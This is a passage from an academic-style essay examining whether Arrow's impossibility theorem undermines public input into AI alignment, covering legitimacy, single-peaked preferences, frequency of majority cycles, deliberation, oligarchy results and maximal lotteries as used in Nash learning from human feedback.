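4. No rule meets all five when there are three or more alternatives.
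5. Therefore, public input cannot legitimately guide an AI system when there are three or more alternatives.

Some advocates of public input do think in terms of collective rankings. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes democratic alignment as turning "the will of the people" into technical constraints, and as searching for consensus rankings as close as possible to individual preferences. Riker argued against this kind of view.

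Only the fourth step is a theorem. The others are claims about what public input is for and what makes it legitimate, and critics have challenged them in different ways:

| Claim | How someone could challenge it |
|---|---|
| Public input must yield a collective ranking | Show that the decision needs only a winner, or agreement on some of the comparisons |
| The ranking must come from individual rankings alone | Let people also report how strongly they prefer one alternative to another |
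| The rule must meet unrestricted domain | Show that the troublesome profiles don't arise on the question at hand |
| The rule must meet independence | Argue that people's views of other alternatives are relevant after all |

Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship are harder to give up, because a consultation that overrode a unanimous view or always followed one participant would hardly count as public input. But a defender of public input needs to refute only one of the claims in the table for the decision in question.

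### What the theorem does and doesn't imply

The strong argument is valid, but its weak point is the third premise, which bases a judgment about every result a rule produces on a fact about the rule itself. A rule that violates a condition for some profiles may still work well on the ballots a developer actually receives.

If one of the four evaluators who ranked CAB had ranked CBA, the cycle would disappear and pairwise majority voting would give the ranking BCA. It would be odd to reject this result because different ballots would have produced a cycle. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* makes a similar complaint about Riker, asking which major issues the cycles apply to and whether we should really doubt that the minimum wage and drug prohibition are popular.

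Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that this kind of reply does not save one important principle, that an election result is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people. The principle is a claim about what legitimacy requires in general, so we can test it on imaginary cases, as philosophers test moral principles. Ingham imagines an election with informed voters, decent candidates, honest campaigns and no fraud. The Borda count elects B, but a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Whoever wins, a majority prefers someone else, so if the will of the people is whatever a majority prefers, no result could be legitimate. Ingham finds this hard to believe, since everybody behaved well and the institutions were sound. He concludes that the principle is false, however rare such cycles may be.

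There are problems with other definitions of the popular will, too. We could say that the people prefer one candidate to another only if at least three quarters of voters do, but with four candidates, even majorities of that size can form a cycle. We could instead use the Borda count, which always gives a ranking, but then what "the people" prefer between two candidates could change even if no voter had changed their mind about those two. Ingham suggests that calling such a ranking the popular will would be "false advertising".

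This does support Riker, but it weakens the strong argument about AI. If Ingham's imaginary election can have a legitimate winner, legitimacy depends on the institutions and on how people behave within them, not on a collective preference that meets Arrow's conditions. Independence may be a sensible requirement for a definition of "what the public wants" without being necessary for a fair voting procedure, but the strong argument works only if it is necessary for both.

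It also doesn't follow that no rule is acceptable just because none is perfect. One method chooses the collective ranking closest to what people reported, which can be measured by counting how many individual views about pairs a ranking contradicts. The 23 evaluators' ballots contain 69 such views, three from each person. The ranking BCA contradicts 30 of them, CAB contradicts 32, and every other ranking contradicts more. BCA is therefore the closest, even though the majorities cycle. Like the Borda count, this method violates independence. Someone may prefer a different measure of closeness or a different method, but that is a dispute about which rule is best. Conitzer and colleagues, who cite Mishra's paper, take the general lesson of the research since Arrow to be that a rule for combining rankings should relax independence. They argue that developers should use social choice theory to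 design public input.

### Companies and experts have to aggregate too

Suppose a company accepts the strong argument and decides how its model should behave without consulting the public. It will probably have several principles in mind, such as helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm. Three possible responses, ranked from best to worst, might come out as ABC on helpfulness, BCA on honesty and CAB on avoiding harm. A is then better than B on two of the three principles, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two, which is Condorcet's cycle with principles in place of voters.

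Arrow's theorem applies to combining rankings by principles as well as rankings by people. In 2011, the philosopher Samir Okasha applied it to the choice between scientific theories, and in 1986 Arrow wrote a book with Hervé Raynaud about decisions with multiple criteria. Patty and Penn (2015), in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, describe social choice as founded on the question of how to reconcile "multiple, competing, goals".

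A panel of experts doesn't avoid the problem. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares democratic approaches with "epistocratic" ones, which rely on ethical theories or on people identified as experts in ethics. Somebody has to find the relevant moral, legal and social reasons, judge their strength and combine them into a verdict about what an AI system may do. Experts disagree about all of these reasons. If each expert ranks the options and the panel combines the rankings, the panel needs an aggregation rule and faces Arrow's theorem like any other group. Dowding notes that the same problems can arise when judges vote in constitutional courts. Constitutionalists hope that laws and earlier judgments will bring the judges' preferences into line, but that is a hope about which preference profiles will occur, and one could have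 similar hopes for the public.

Companies do have some ways around Arrow's theorem that are less attractive for a public vote. A company could put its principles in strict order, so that avoiding harm always decides the matter and the other principles only break ties. Avoiding harm would then be a dictator in Arrow's sense, which may be acceptable for a principle even though it isn't for a person. But a tiny reduction in harm would outweigh any gain in helpfulness. A company could also judge that B is slightly less helpful than A but much less harmful, which uses more information than rankings contain. Weighing two principles may be easier than comparing the strength of two people's preferences, a comparison Arrow thought made no sense. Still, anyone who lets experts use judgments of strength has to explain why members of the public may not.

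A chief executive deciding alone from a settled ranking of all the options would avoid the theorem, because one person's ranking needs no aggregation. The decisions would be coherent, but the arrangement would be a dictatorship in the ordinary sense. If a company excludes the public but still weighs several people's views or several principles, its decisions can still be incoherent.

### Legitimacy without a collective preference

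People can have good reasons to consult the public even if they don't expect to discover a popular will. Steingrüber and Baum note that reasonable people disagree about ethics and about how to settle ethical questions, so a company can't justify its rules just by showing that they are correct. Letting the affected people help decide might give the rules a political justification when they lack a theoretical one. Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about how far this argument extends. Its advocates would have to show, for example, that an AI system's rules can really coerce its users, and that democratic procedures would make the coercion legitimate. They suggest that a mixture of expert judgment and public participation may work better than either alone.

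They also treat RLHF and constitutional AI as techniques for putting rules into a model, which leaves open who chose the rules. Citizens could agree on a set of principles and leave engineers to decide how to train a model on them. Mishra's result about voting rules for RLHF would not show whether the citizens had chosen those principles legitimately. Bachmann and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment from collective control, which also covers who participates at each stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome.

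One account of legitimacy without a popular will is procedural. Ingham (2013) considers an assembly in which all citizens have equal rights and laws need majority support, so any majority can block any proposal. We can describe that power without saying anything about what the people as a whole prefer, so the theorem doesn't threaten it. Representatives are in a more difficult position, because we expect them to respond to citizens' preferences. Ingham shows that if they try to do this when there is no Condorcet winner, they must treat citizens unequally, or sometimes choose a policy that everybody thinks is worse than another, or sometimes switch from one policy to another after the first has gained support against the second.

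Ingham therefore thinks that Riker drew the wrong political lesson. If Riker's premises are sound, they favor letting citizens decide directly over letting officials decide for them. By the same reasoning, an AI company that surveys the public and then makes its own decision needs some account of what it means to respond to the answers, while a citizens' panel with the power to adopt the rules does not.

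In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a contractualist account, in which legitimacy comes from agreement. They argue that an AI system should not aim to satisfy people's combined preferences, but should follow standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people with a stake in it. In one of their examples, most users might say that they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers would not show whether they think such a model is acceptable once they consider the law and the interests of writers. On the contractualist view, people can agree on a standard for different reasons, even if each would have ranked a different standard first. Different AI systems can also have different standards, so they do not all need the same set of rules.

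Defenders of Riker can answer that negotiations often fail. If the participants then vote, they need a voting rule, which is the regress Gabriel worried about. If they insist on unanimity, the existing arrangement stays in place by default, which suits whoever benefits from it, and for many AI systems this will be the company. A fair procedure doesn't remove the influence of the voting rule either. Dowding takes Riker's point to be that we can't expect democracy to reveal what the public "truly" wants, and a proceduralist can accept this. A company could then report that participants chose response C by a Borda count that everyone had agreed on beforehand, but not that C is simply what the public prefers, since 13 of the 23 evaluators prefer B.

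Riker's own alternative has also drawn objections. Mackie argues in the chapter *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* that it fails. One objection is that if election results are arbitrary, officials may have no reason to behave well, because voters might remove them whatever they do. Dowding replies that the threat of removal works as long as bad officials are more likely than good ones to lose. Ingham doubts that Riker's theory requires even this. He imagines a rule under which an official leaves office only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all land on six. Voters could still remove the official, so Riker's theory gives no grounds for calling the rule undemocratic.

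The popular veto does not carry over easily to AI companies. Citizens can't vote out the executives who decide how a chatbot behaves, as they can a legislator. At most they can elect governments that regulate the company. Someone who uses Riker's argument to justify leaving these decisions to the companies therefore gives up the one safeguard Riker thought democracy could provide.

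## Limits on which preferences occur

Unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle every possible profile, including profiles no real group would produce. But if everyone judges the alternatives by the same standard, many profiles can't occur, and majority voting may meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

### One scale and Black's theorem

Suppose a panel has to decide how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about the safe dose of a painkiller. It considers five levels of caution:

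1. Answer in full.
2. Answer with a warning.
3. Repeat only what the packet says.
4. Refer the person to a pharmacist.
5. Refuse to discuss it.

A member's ranking is single-peaked on this scale if the member has a favorite level and likes the others less and less as they get further from it in either direction. Someone whose favorite is level 2 must prefer 3 to 4 and 4 to 5, but can rank level 1 anywhere below level 2. If $p_i$ is person $i$'s favorite, the condition is:

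$$x P_i y \quad \text{whenever} \quad y < x \le p_i \ \text{ or } \ p_i \le x < y$$

The members can disagree about how cautious the chatbot should be, as long as they agree that the choice is about caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cost and left-right political position as other scales that can produce single-peaked preferences.

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are all single-peaked on the same scale, pairwise majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favorite first. If the panel has nine members whose favorite levels are 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, the median is the fifth, level 3. Six members have a favorite at level 3 or below, and all of them prefer level 3 to anything stricter. Five have a favorite at level 3 or above, and all of them prefer it to anything more permissive.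 Level 3 therefore beats every other level, although level 1 would win under plurality because it has the most first choices. The same reasoning works for any odd number of voters, because the median voter and the voters on either side of the median together form a majority.

If level 3 is crossed off every ballot, the rankings of the remaining four levels are still single-peaked, so there is a new median, which beats the other three and takes second place. Repeating this step puts all five levels in order, with each level beating every level below it, so no cycle is possible.

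Majority voting satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and it has no dictator as long as no member is the median voter in every profile that can occur. The only condition it fails here is unrestricted domain. Arrow's proof doesn't work because its shrinking step uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which put each alternative last once, and nobody with single-peaked preferences can put the middle of three alternatives last. Choosing the median favorite is also strategy-proof here, so nobody can gain by misreporting their own favorite.

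With an even number of voters, majority voting can fail to produce a transitive ranking even when preferences are single-peaked. In the encyclopedia's example, one voter ranks CAB and another BCA, both single-peaked on the scale B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, so transitivity requires A to tie with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Adding one fixed "phantom" ballot that is single-peaked on the same scale makes the number of ballots odd, which solves the problem.

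A more serious problem is that people may not share the scale. Some may think a vague answer is worse than an honest refusal. Suppose one panel member ranks the full answer first, then refusal, then the packet text. Another ranks the packet text first, then the full answer, then refusal. A third ranks refusal first, then the packet text, then the full answer. Only the first ranking is not single-peaked, but it is enough to create a cycle in which majorities prefer the full answer to refusal, refusal to the packet text, and the packet text to the full answer.

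Restrictions other than single-peakedness can also prevent cycles. Mathematicians call a set of rankings a Condorcet domain if majority voting always produces a ranking when voters choose their ballots from that set. According to *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023), the guarantee for voters who share a left-right scale prompted the search for other Condorcet domains. Majority voting also avoids cycles when more than half the voters have the same ranking, since the result is their ranking.

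### Several dimensions at once

People who compare chatbot responses usually care about more than caution. Suppose response A is the most cautious, B has the best tone and C is the most politically balanced. If three groups of equal size each prioritize a different quality, they could easily rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, which again produces Condorcet's cycle.

Compromise doesn't remove the problem. Suppose three people must set two dials from 0 to 10, one for caution and one for friendliness. Person 1's ideal setting is (2, 2), person 2's is (8, 2) and person 3's is (5, 8), with caution listed first. Each person prefers settings closer to their ideal. The table gives squared distances, so lower numbers are better.

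| Setting | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| (5, 2) | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | 53 | 32 |
| (10, 8) | 100 | 40 | 25 |

The group starts at (5, 4), a reasonable compromise. Persons 1 and 2 vote to move to (5, 2), then persons 1 and 3 vote for (1, 4), and finally persons 2 and 3 vote for (10, 8). After these three majority votes, every member thinks the group's setting is worse than the one it started with.

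In 1967, the economist Charles Plott worked out when a setting can survive all such challenges. If the number of people is odd, no two share an ideal, and everyone judges settings by distance from their own ideal, the setting must be one person's ideal, and the others must form pairs whose ideals lie in exactly opposite directions from it. If person 3's ideal were (5, 2), directly between the other two, no other setting could beat it, because any move would be worse for person 3 and at least one of the others. But if person 3's ideal were (5, 3), persons 1 and 2 would both prefer (5, 2) to it, and every other setting would also lose to some alternative. Such exact symmetry is very unlikely in a real group.

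The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, for preferences of this kind, a series of majority votes can lead from any setting to any other if every setting would lose a majority vote to some alternative. A chair who knew everyone's ideal setting could therefore lead the group to any setting the chair liked.

McKelvey's theorem shows that such a path exists, but a group won't necessarily follow it. To lead a group along it, the chair needs complete control over the proposals and enough rounds of voting, and the voters must never think ahead. A chair has much less room to steer a panel that votes once on four draft policies, although whoever wrote the drafts still has influence.

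The panel could also vote on each dial separately. The median for caution is 5 and the median for friendliness is 2, so the panel would choose (5, 2). This works if people's views on caution don't depend on how friendly the chatbot is. But persons 1 and 3 would still prefer the package (1, 4). The result is stable only because the procedure doesn't let anyone propose that package, so whoever divides the question into parts affects the answer.

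*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cycles in data on language models, treating measures of performance, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as the voters and the models as the alternatives. It finds that cycles are widespread across the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when measures of accuracy and efficiency are combined. This criterion is easy to meet, because a subject counts if any three measures produce a cycle among any three models. Six measures give 20 sets of three, and each set has many trios of models to search. The result shows that speed and accuracy often rank models differently, but it doesn't show how often people's rankings form a cycle.

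### How often cycles happen

A common starting point is to assume that people rank the alternatives at random. Three voters who each pick one of the six strict rankings of A, B and C can produce $6^3 = 216$ profiles. A cycle occurs only if they hold ABC, BCA and CAB, in any of six arrangements, or the reverse rankings ACB, CBA and BAC, in another six. That makes 12 profiles out of 216, or 5.6 percent. As the number of voters grows, the chance approaches

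$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.088$$

or nearly 9 percent. More alternatives make cycles more likely. With very many voters, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is about 18 percent for four alternatives and 25 percent for five.

Language models can produce a huge number of responses to any prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that under certain assumptions a cycle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as their number, $n$, grows:

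$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. They assume at least three people, each with a strict ranking of all the responses, chosen independently of the others. The rankings can be completely random or follow a Luce model, in which better responses have larger weights. In that model, a person fills first place with a probability proportional to each response's weight, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between fixed positive limits, so no response can be overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest.

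Random rankings of many responses are very likely to produce a cycle. If three people rank 300 responses at random, the responses can be divided into 100 separate trios, each with a one in 18 chance of forming a cycle. The trios are independent, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3 percent.

A cycle among three poor responses does no harm if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. But Liu and colleagues also proved that the chance of having a Condorcet winner falls toward zero as the number of responses, $n$, grows. With three people, it falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely.

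These results depend heavily on the assumption that people's rankings are largely random. If everyone's rankings were single-peaked on one scale, there would be no cycles among an odd number of people, however many responses they ranked. There may also be fewer real choices than responses, and a cycle among three paraphrases of the same medical advice would hardly matter. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the space of possible responses as effectively unbounded but notes that models often express the same answer in many slightly different ways.

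Even for three responses, the chance of a cycle depends on what we mean by random. Liu and colleagues estimate a 6 percent chance if every way of dividing a population among the six rankings is equally likely. The 9 percent figure applies if each person picks a ranking at random. A large population is then split almost evenly among the six rankings, so small differences decide every pairwise vote.

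Real electorates are less divided than that. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in nearly 2,000 elections and a large collection of online polls:

| Elections or polls | Total | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 |

Fewer than one percent of the elections had no Condorcet winner, and the two American cases were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes.

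About 26 percent of the online polls had no Condorcet winner. Some of these had ties rather than cycles, and ties are common in small groups. The polls with a winner had an average of 33 ballots and nine options. A consultation that asks a few dozen people to rank many principles for a chatbot would resemble these polls more than an American election. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), whose data also include sports results, likewise finds large differences between kinds of ranking. In its data, 86 percent of cases have a Condorcet winner, but only 37 percent of those that rank cities do.

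### Cycles in people's judgments of AI models

Most of the measurements for AI come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses Arena data on text, images, vision and search. In each dataset, one model beats all the others head to head, though the others could still form a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three of the 20 models in an Arena dataset of 33,000 conversations.

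In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) looked for a subtler inconsistency than a majority cycle. Suppose voters choose model A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 60 percent of the time. There is no majority cycle, because A comes first, B second and C third. But if each model had a single score, as the usual formula for a reward model assumes, A's scoring lead over C would be the sum of the other two leads, and voters would choose A over C about 69 percent of the time. Xing measured how much of the variation in voters' choices no set of scores could explain.

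The analysis covers 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, after removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The unexplained share was 4.2 percent, against an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where scores explained everything except chance. Only about one simulation in 125 produced a share that large, so the inconsistency is probably real, but small. Xing suspects that people notice some differences between answers more easily than others, and found the largest estimated excess for coding questions, where quality may be harder to judge. But the data can't confirm this explanation, because combining votes from different people about different questions can produce the same pattern.

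Chatbot Arena also can't show how often a group's rankings of responses to one prompt form a cycle, because its users vote on their own questions and usually see only two answers at a time. Tests of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups to consider, provide better data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes 2,710 groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements. With random rankings, about 14 percent of such groups would have no Condorcet winner. Nasipuri and colleagues use the data to test a way of fitting scores and don't report how many groups had cycles.

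### Whether deliberation helps

Organizers of a consultation might make cycles less likely by letting people talk first. The political theorist David Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion could turn people's initial preferences into single-peaked ones. Christian List and John Dryzek argued in 2003 that it can help even if it only brings preferences closer to that pattern. Discussion could lead people to agree on what the question is about even when they still disagree on the answer. For example, a panel might come to see the painkiller question as a choice between more caution and less.

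List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea in 2013 with data from deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers questions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, puts questions to experts and then answers the original questions again. The researchers looked for the scale on which the largest share of participants had single-peaked rankings, and measured that share.

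This share is 19 of the 23 evaluators, or 83 percent. Only the four who ranked ABC put C last, so the other 19 rankings are single-peaked with C in the middle. If those 19 voted alone, C would beat A by 15 to 4 and B by 10 to 9. Adding the other four evaluators creates a cycle, so even a high share does not rule one out.

List and colleagues found that the share generally rose after deliberation. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People did not generally move closer to agreement on which policy was best, so the change wasn't just a by-product of consensus.

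Comparing answers before and after an event can't show which part of it changed people's minds. In an earlier experiment, published in 2010, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues randomly split participants in a New Haven deliberative poll into two groups. One discussed airport expansion first and the other started with sharing tax revenue between towns, so each group served as a comparison for the other. The discussions had only a slight effect on the airport question, already a prominent local issue, and a much larger effect on revenue sharing. Deliberation may therefore help more with an unfamiliar question about a chatbot's settings than with a well-known dispute about AI and jobs.

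Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy, however, simulated deliberation in 2021 and found that it tends to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them when participants are strongly biased toward their own opinions. Briefing materials might also produce agreement on a scale by presenting the issue on that scale, in which case the organizers, not the participants, would have chosen it.

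Critics such as Jack Knight and James Johnson have also objected that deliberation can reveal new dimensions of an issue. A panel might at first see the painkiller question as one about caution. Then one member points out that some users can't easily reach a pharmacist, and another says that warnings can sound condescending to people with chronic pain. The members now have to consider access and tone as well as caution, and if they weigh these differently, their rankings could form a cycle that wasn't there before. Discouraging such comments would keep the rankings simpler, but the panel would then decide without information its members consider important.

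## Doing without a complete collective ranking

When people's rankings produce a majority cycle, majority voting can't put the alternatives in order. But a chatbot gives one answer at a time and a university adopts one policy, so a complete ranking may not be necessary. Arrow's social ordering condition, which requires one, may therefore be too strong.

### Why the path matters

Buchanan objected that groups need not be rational in the way individuals are. His objection has some force, because a majority cycle only means that different majorities want different things. Arrow replied that transitivity keeps the final choice from depending on the order in which options are considered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow did not develop this idea further, but Charles Plott did in 1973.

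Plott imagined a group that splits a long list of alternatives into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses again from the survivors. If $C(S)$ is what the group chooses from a set $S$, path independence requires that, for any sets $S$ and $T$:

$$C(S \cup T) = C(C(S) \cup C(T))$$

Developers might well work like this, since nobody can compare hundreds of responses at once. If the 23 evaluators choose by majority vote, the result depends on the batches:

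| Batches | Survivors | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; B and C | A and B | A |
| A and C; B and C | C and B | B |
| A and B; A and C | A and C | C |

Whoever sorts the responses into batches therefore determines which response wins. Buchanan may be right that a group has no mind of its own and so need not have consistent preferences, but its members can still object to the sorter choosing the winner.

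Plott also found that path independence requires slightly less than a social ordering. It requires strict preferences to be transitive, but not ties. A group could rank A level with B and B level with C, yet put A strictly above C. It would then choose A and B from the three, since no option beats either of them.

### Oligarchies and vetoes

Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can meet this weaker requirement together with Arrow's other four conditions. For example, a rule could rank one alternative strictly above another when everybody does, and otherwise treat the two as tied. Sen didn't expect people to like the rule he found. Under this unanimity rule, all three responses are tied, because the 23 evaluators disagree on every comparison.

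The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every rule of this type has a similar defect. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014), which he wrote in 1969, calls these rules "liberum veto" oligarchies, after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. Each rule has a set of oligarchs who get their way whenever they all agree, and if the set has only one member, that person is a dictator. If even one oligarch strictly prefers A to B, the group can't rank B strictly above A.

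Arrow's proof helps explain this result. Its first step shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. This step uses only strict preferences, so it still works. The next step splits a decisive group in two and shows that one part is decisive alone, but it needs full transitivity when two options tie. Without full transitivity, repeated splitting can stop while the group still has several members, who form the oligarchy.

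If three of the 23 evaluators are the oligarchs, they overrule the other 20 whenever the three agree. If the rule treats everybody equally, all 23 are oligarchs and a single dissenter can force a tie. In a later paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard calls such a system "vastly unsatisfactory". Leaving disputed pairs unranked instead of tied also leads to an oligarchy.

We could relax the condition further and require only that strict preferences never form a cycle. With three responses, requiring 16 of the 23 votes for a strict preference prevents cycles. A cycle would need at least 48 votes across its three contests, but each evaluator can support at most two of the three results, for a total of at most 46. No evaluator has a veto under this rule. However, the largest majority in the example is 15, so all three responses tie again.

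The threshold also has to rise with the number of alternatives. With 23 voters, the threshold is 21 votes for ten responses and unanimity for 23 or more, which gives every voter a veto. This relaxation therefore helps very little with language models, which can produce any number of responses.

### Asking only for a winner

The group may need only a winner. It could then use a rule that names one or more winners and always picks the Condorcet winner alone if there is one. A natural version of independence for such a rule is that if X wins and Y doesn't, Y can't become a winner unless somebody changes how they rank X relative to Y.

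This means nobody can win on the 23 ballots. If every voter moves B to the bottom of their ballot, C becomes the Condorcet winner, because it beats A by 15 to 8 and everyone prefers it to B. No voter has switched the order of A and C, so A can't win on the original ballots either. Moving C to the bottom rules out B in the same way, and moving A to the bottom rules out C. Conitzer and colleagues point to a more general theorem, similar to Arrow's, for rules that choose a single winner or a set of winners.

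A group that makes only one decision can use more voting rules. Gibbard traces Arrow's result mainly to a clash between independence and a requirement he calls fixity. Independence here means that a choice shouldn't depend on preferences about unavailable alternatives. Fixity means that every choice is determined by a single collective preference that stays the same whatever is available. A panel that chooses once from a fixed list doesn't need fixity, so it can use the Borda count and pick response C.

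But suppose lawyers then rule out response A. If the panel counts again, B beats C by 13 to 10, even though A had come last. The panel must either accept that removing a loser can change the winner or refuse to reopen the decision.

A rule could instead declare all three responses winners. That fairly reflects the evaluators' disagreement, but somebody still has to choose one. If no response has a better claim than the others, the group could choose one at random.

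### Maximal lotteries

A lottery gives each alternative a probability. Germain Kreweras proposed a way to choose the probabilities in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Let $M(x,y)$ be the majority margin, the number of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every rival lottery $q$:

$$\sum_x \sum_y p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y) \ge 0$$

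If we draw one response from $p$ and a second from any other lottery, the response from $p$ does at least as well on average.

We can think of this as a zero-sum game in which two players secretly choose responses, and the first player wins the majority margin from the second. In a majority cycle, the game resembles rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes, and a player who always chooses the same response will lose to an opponent who notices. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average.

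For the 23 evaluators, the maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. The table gives the margins against each response an opponent could choose.

| Response drawn | Probability | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/11 | 0 | +1 | −7 |
| B | 7/11 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| C | 1/11 | +7 | −3 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

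Against A, for example, the average is $\frac{7}{11}(-1) + \frac{1}{11}(7) = 0$. Since the lottery breaks even against each single response, it breaks even against any mixture of them. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C is the Borda winner, but it gets the lowest probability because A beats B by just one vote.

A computer can find a maximal lottery efficiently even for long lists, and there is almost always only one. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, so the lottery doesn't divide probability according to support. If one CAB evaluator switches to CBA, B becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability rises from 64 to 100 percent. Random dictatorship, which follows one ballot drawn at random, would still choose A about a third of the time.

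*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) shows that if a group ranks lotteries instead of single alternatives, suitable versions of Arrow's conditions allow exactly one rule that treats everyone equally, and the maximal lotteries are its top choices. However, the collective preferences between lotteries don't have to be transitive, and individuals must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better result, regardless of how much better it is. An evaluator who ranks A above B and B above C must therefore be indifferent between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C, even if C is dangerous medical advice.

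### Training a model toward the lottery

Choosing a mayor by lot would surprise most voters, but language models already choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently each time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that this randomness could be fair on controversial questions, because any single answer will leave out something relevant.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a way to train a model toward such a lottery. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it doesn't give each response a single score, a preference model can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that does best against its toughest rival $\pi'$:

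$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ preferred to } \pi')$$

This game is equivalent to the previous one, but its payoffs are preference probabilities instead of majority margins. With $n$ people who all have strict preferences, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $x$ to $y$ is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{M(x,y)}{2n}$. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the method's solution coincides with Fishburn's maximal lotteries.

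In each of many training rounds, the model and a rival answer the same prompt, and the preference model compares their answers. Training makes the model's answer more likely if it would probably win. In the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the rival is a blend of the current model and the starting model, so developers don't have to store every earlier version. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Munos and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to the equilibrium of the game with this penalty, in a simplified setting that treats each response's probability as a separate number. Because of the penalty, the result stays closer to the starting model than a true maximal lottery would.

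In one of their examples, three types of people have preferences that together form a cycle among three responses. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, the responses have equilibrium probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 percent. A reward model leads to the same response every time, and a small change in the population can change which response that is. They also trained models to summarize text. The best blend beat an RLHF model in about 60 percent of comparisons judged by another language model, though they warn that this isn't a fair test of the two approaches.

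In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a small language model that had to name a favorite color, using 2,048 comparisons generated from invented populations. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, the model trained toward the lottery output red, blue and green about a third of the time each, while the RLHF model always output green. When three of five people ranked blue first, the lottery model almost always output blue and the RLHF model almost always output red.

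Maura-Rivero and colleagues also report that their method satisfies independence, because adding green to a choice between red and blue didn't change the result. But blue was the Condorcet winner in that test. In a cycle, adding a third option can change the result substantially. If the 23 evaluators had only A and B to choose from, A would be certain to win, by 12 votes to 11, but with C added, B is more than twice as likely to win as A.

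### When chance is a poor judge

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes a defense of maximal lotteries according to which nothing could be fairer, but "public opinion must first be consulted, and perhaps educated". Some of the public's doubts would be reasonable. A university can't flip a coin for each student to decide who may use a chatbot for coursework. It could draw lots once and apply the result to everyone, but it might be stuck for years with a policy that had a one in eleven chance of being drawn.

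Drawing a new response each time also creates a safety problem. Suppose response A answers a dangerous request in full detail and the other two refuse. If A has a probability of 3/11, someone who asks five times has about an 80 percent chance of getting the details at least once. A lottery over answers is much safer for questions of taste or emphasis, where asking again does no harm.

The probabilities also depend on who takes part. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) warns that small shifts in the population can change them, and proposes lotteries that perform as well as possible in the worst case among plausible populations.

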